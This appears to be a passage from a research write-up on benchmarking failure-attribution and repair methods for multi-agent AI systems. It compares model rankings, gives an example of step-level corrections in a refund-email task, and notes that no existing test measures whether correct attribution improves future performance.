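The models that agree with a label most often are not necessarily the best at repairs. Canale and Soulis used the step that most of the other models chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra matched it most often, in 87% of the failures, but came eighth for repairs. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. This is weak evidence that the two abilities differ, because the repair ranking is unstable. Repair rankings from two halves of the failures had a correlation of only 0.47.

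Whether a correction works depends on what it changes as well as where. In one ReplayRCA run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, at step 42. The agent then failed all five continuations, although it succeeded in three of five when nothing changed at that step.

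These tests mostly measure success on tasks the agents had already failed, while a developer wants fewer failures on new ones. In the birthplaces team, for example, telling the verifier to check for missing presidents might prevent similar errors on other tasks, or it might make the verifier reject lists that are already complete.

A direct test would run three versions of the team on new tasks: the original, one with a change to the agent the method blamed, and one with a similar change to an agent it did not blame. If the second version did best, the attribution would have been useful. If both changed versions improved equally, the developer could have just written better instructions without the attribution. Neither ReplayRCA nor the tests of TRAJDEBUG make this comparison, so how much a correct attribution improves a team's future work remains largely unmeasured.
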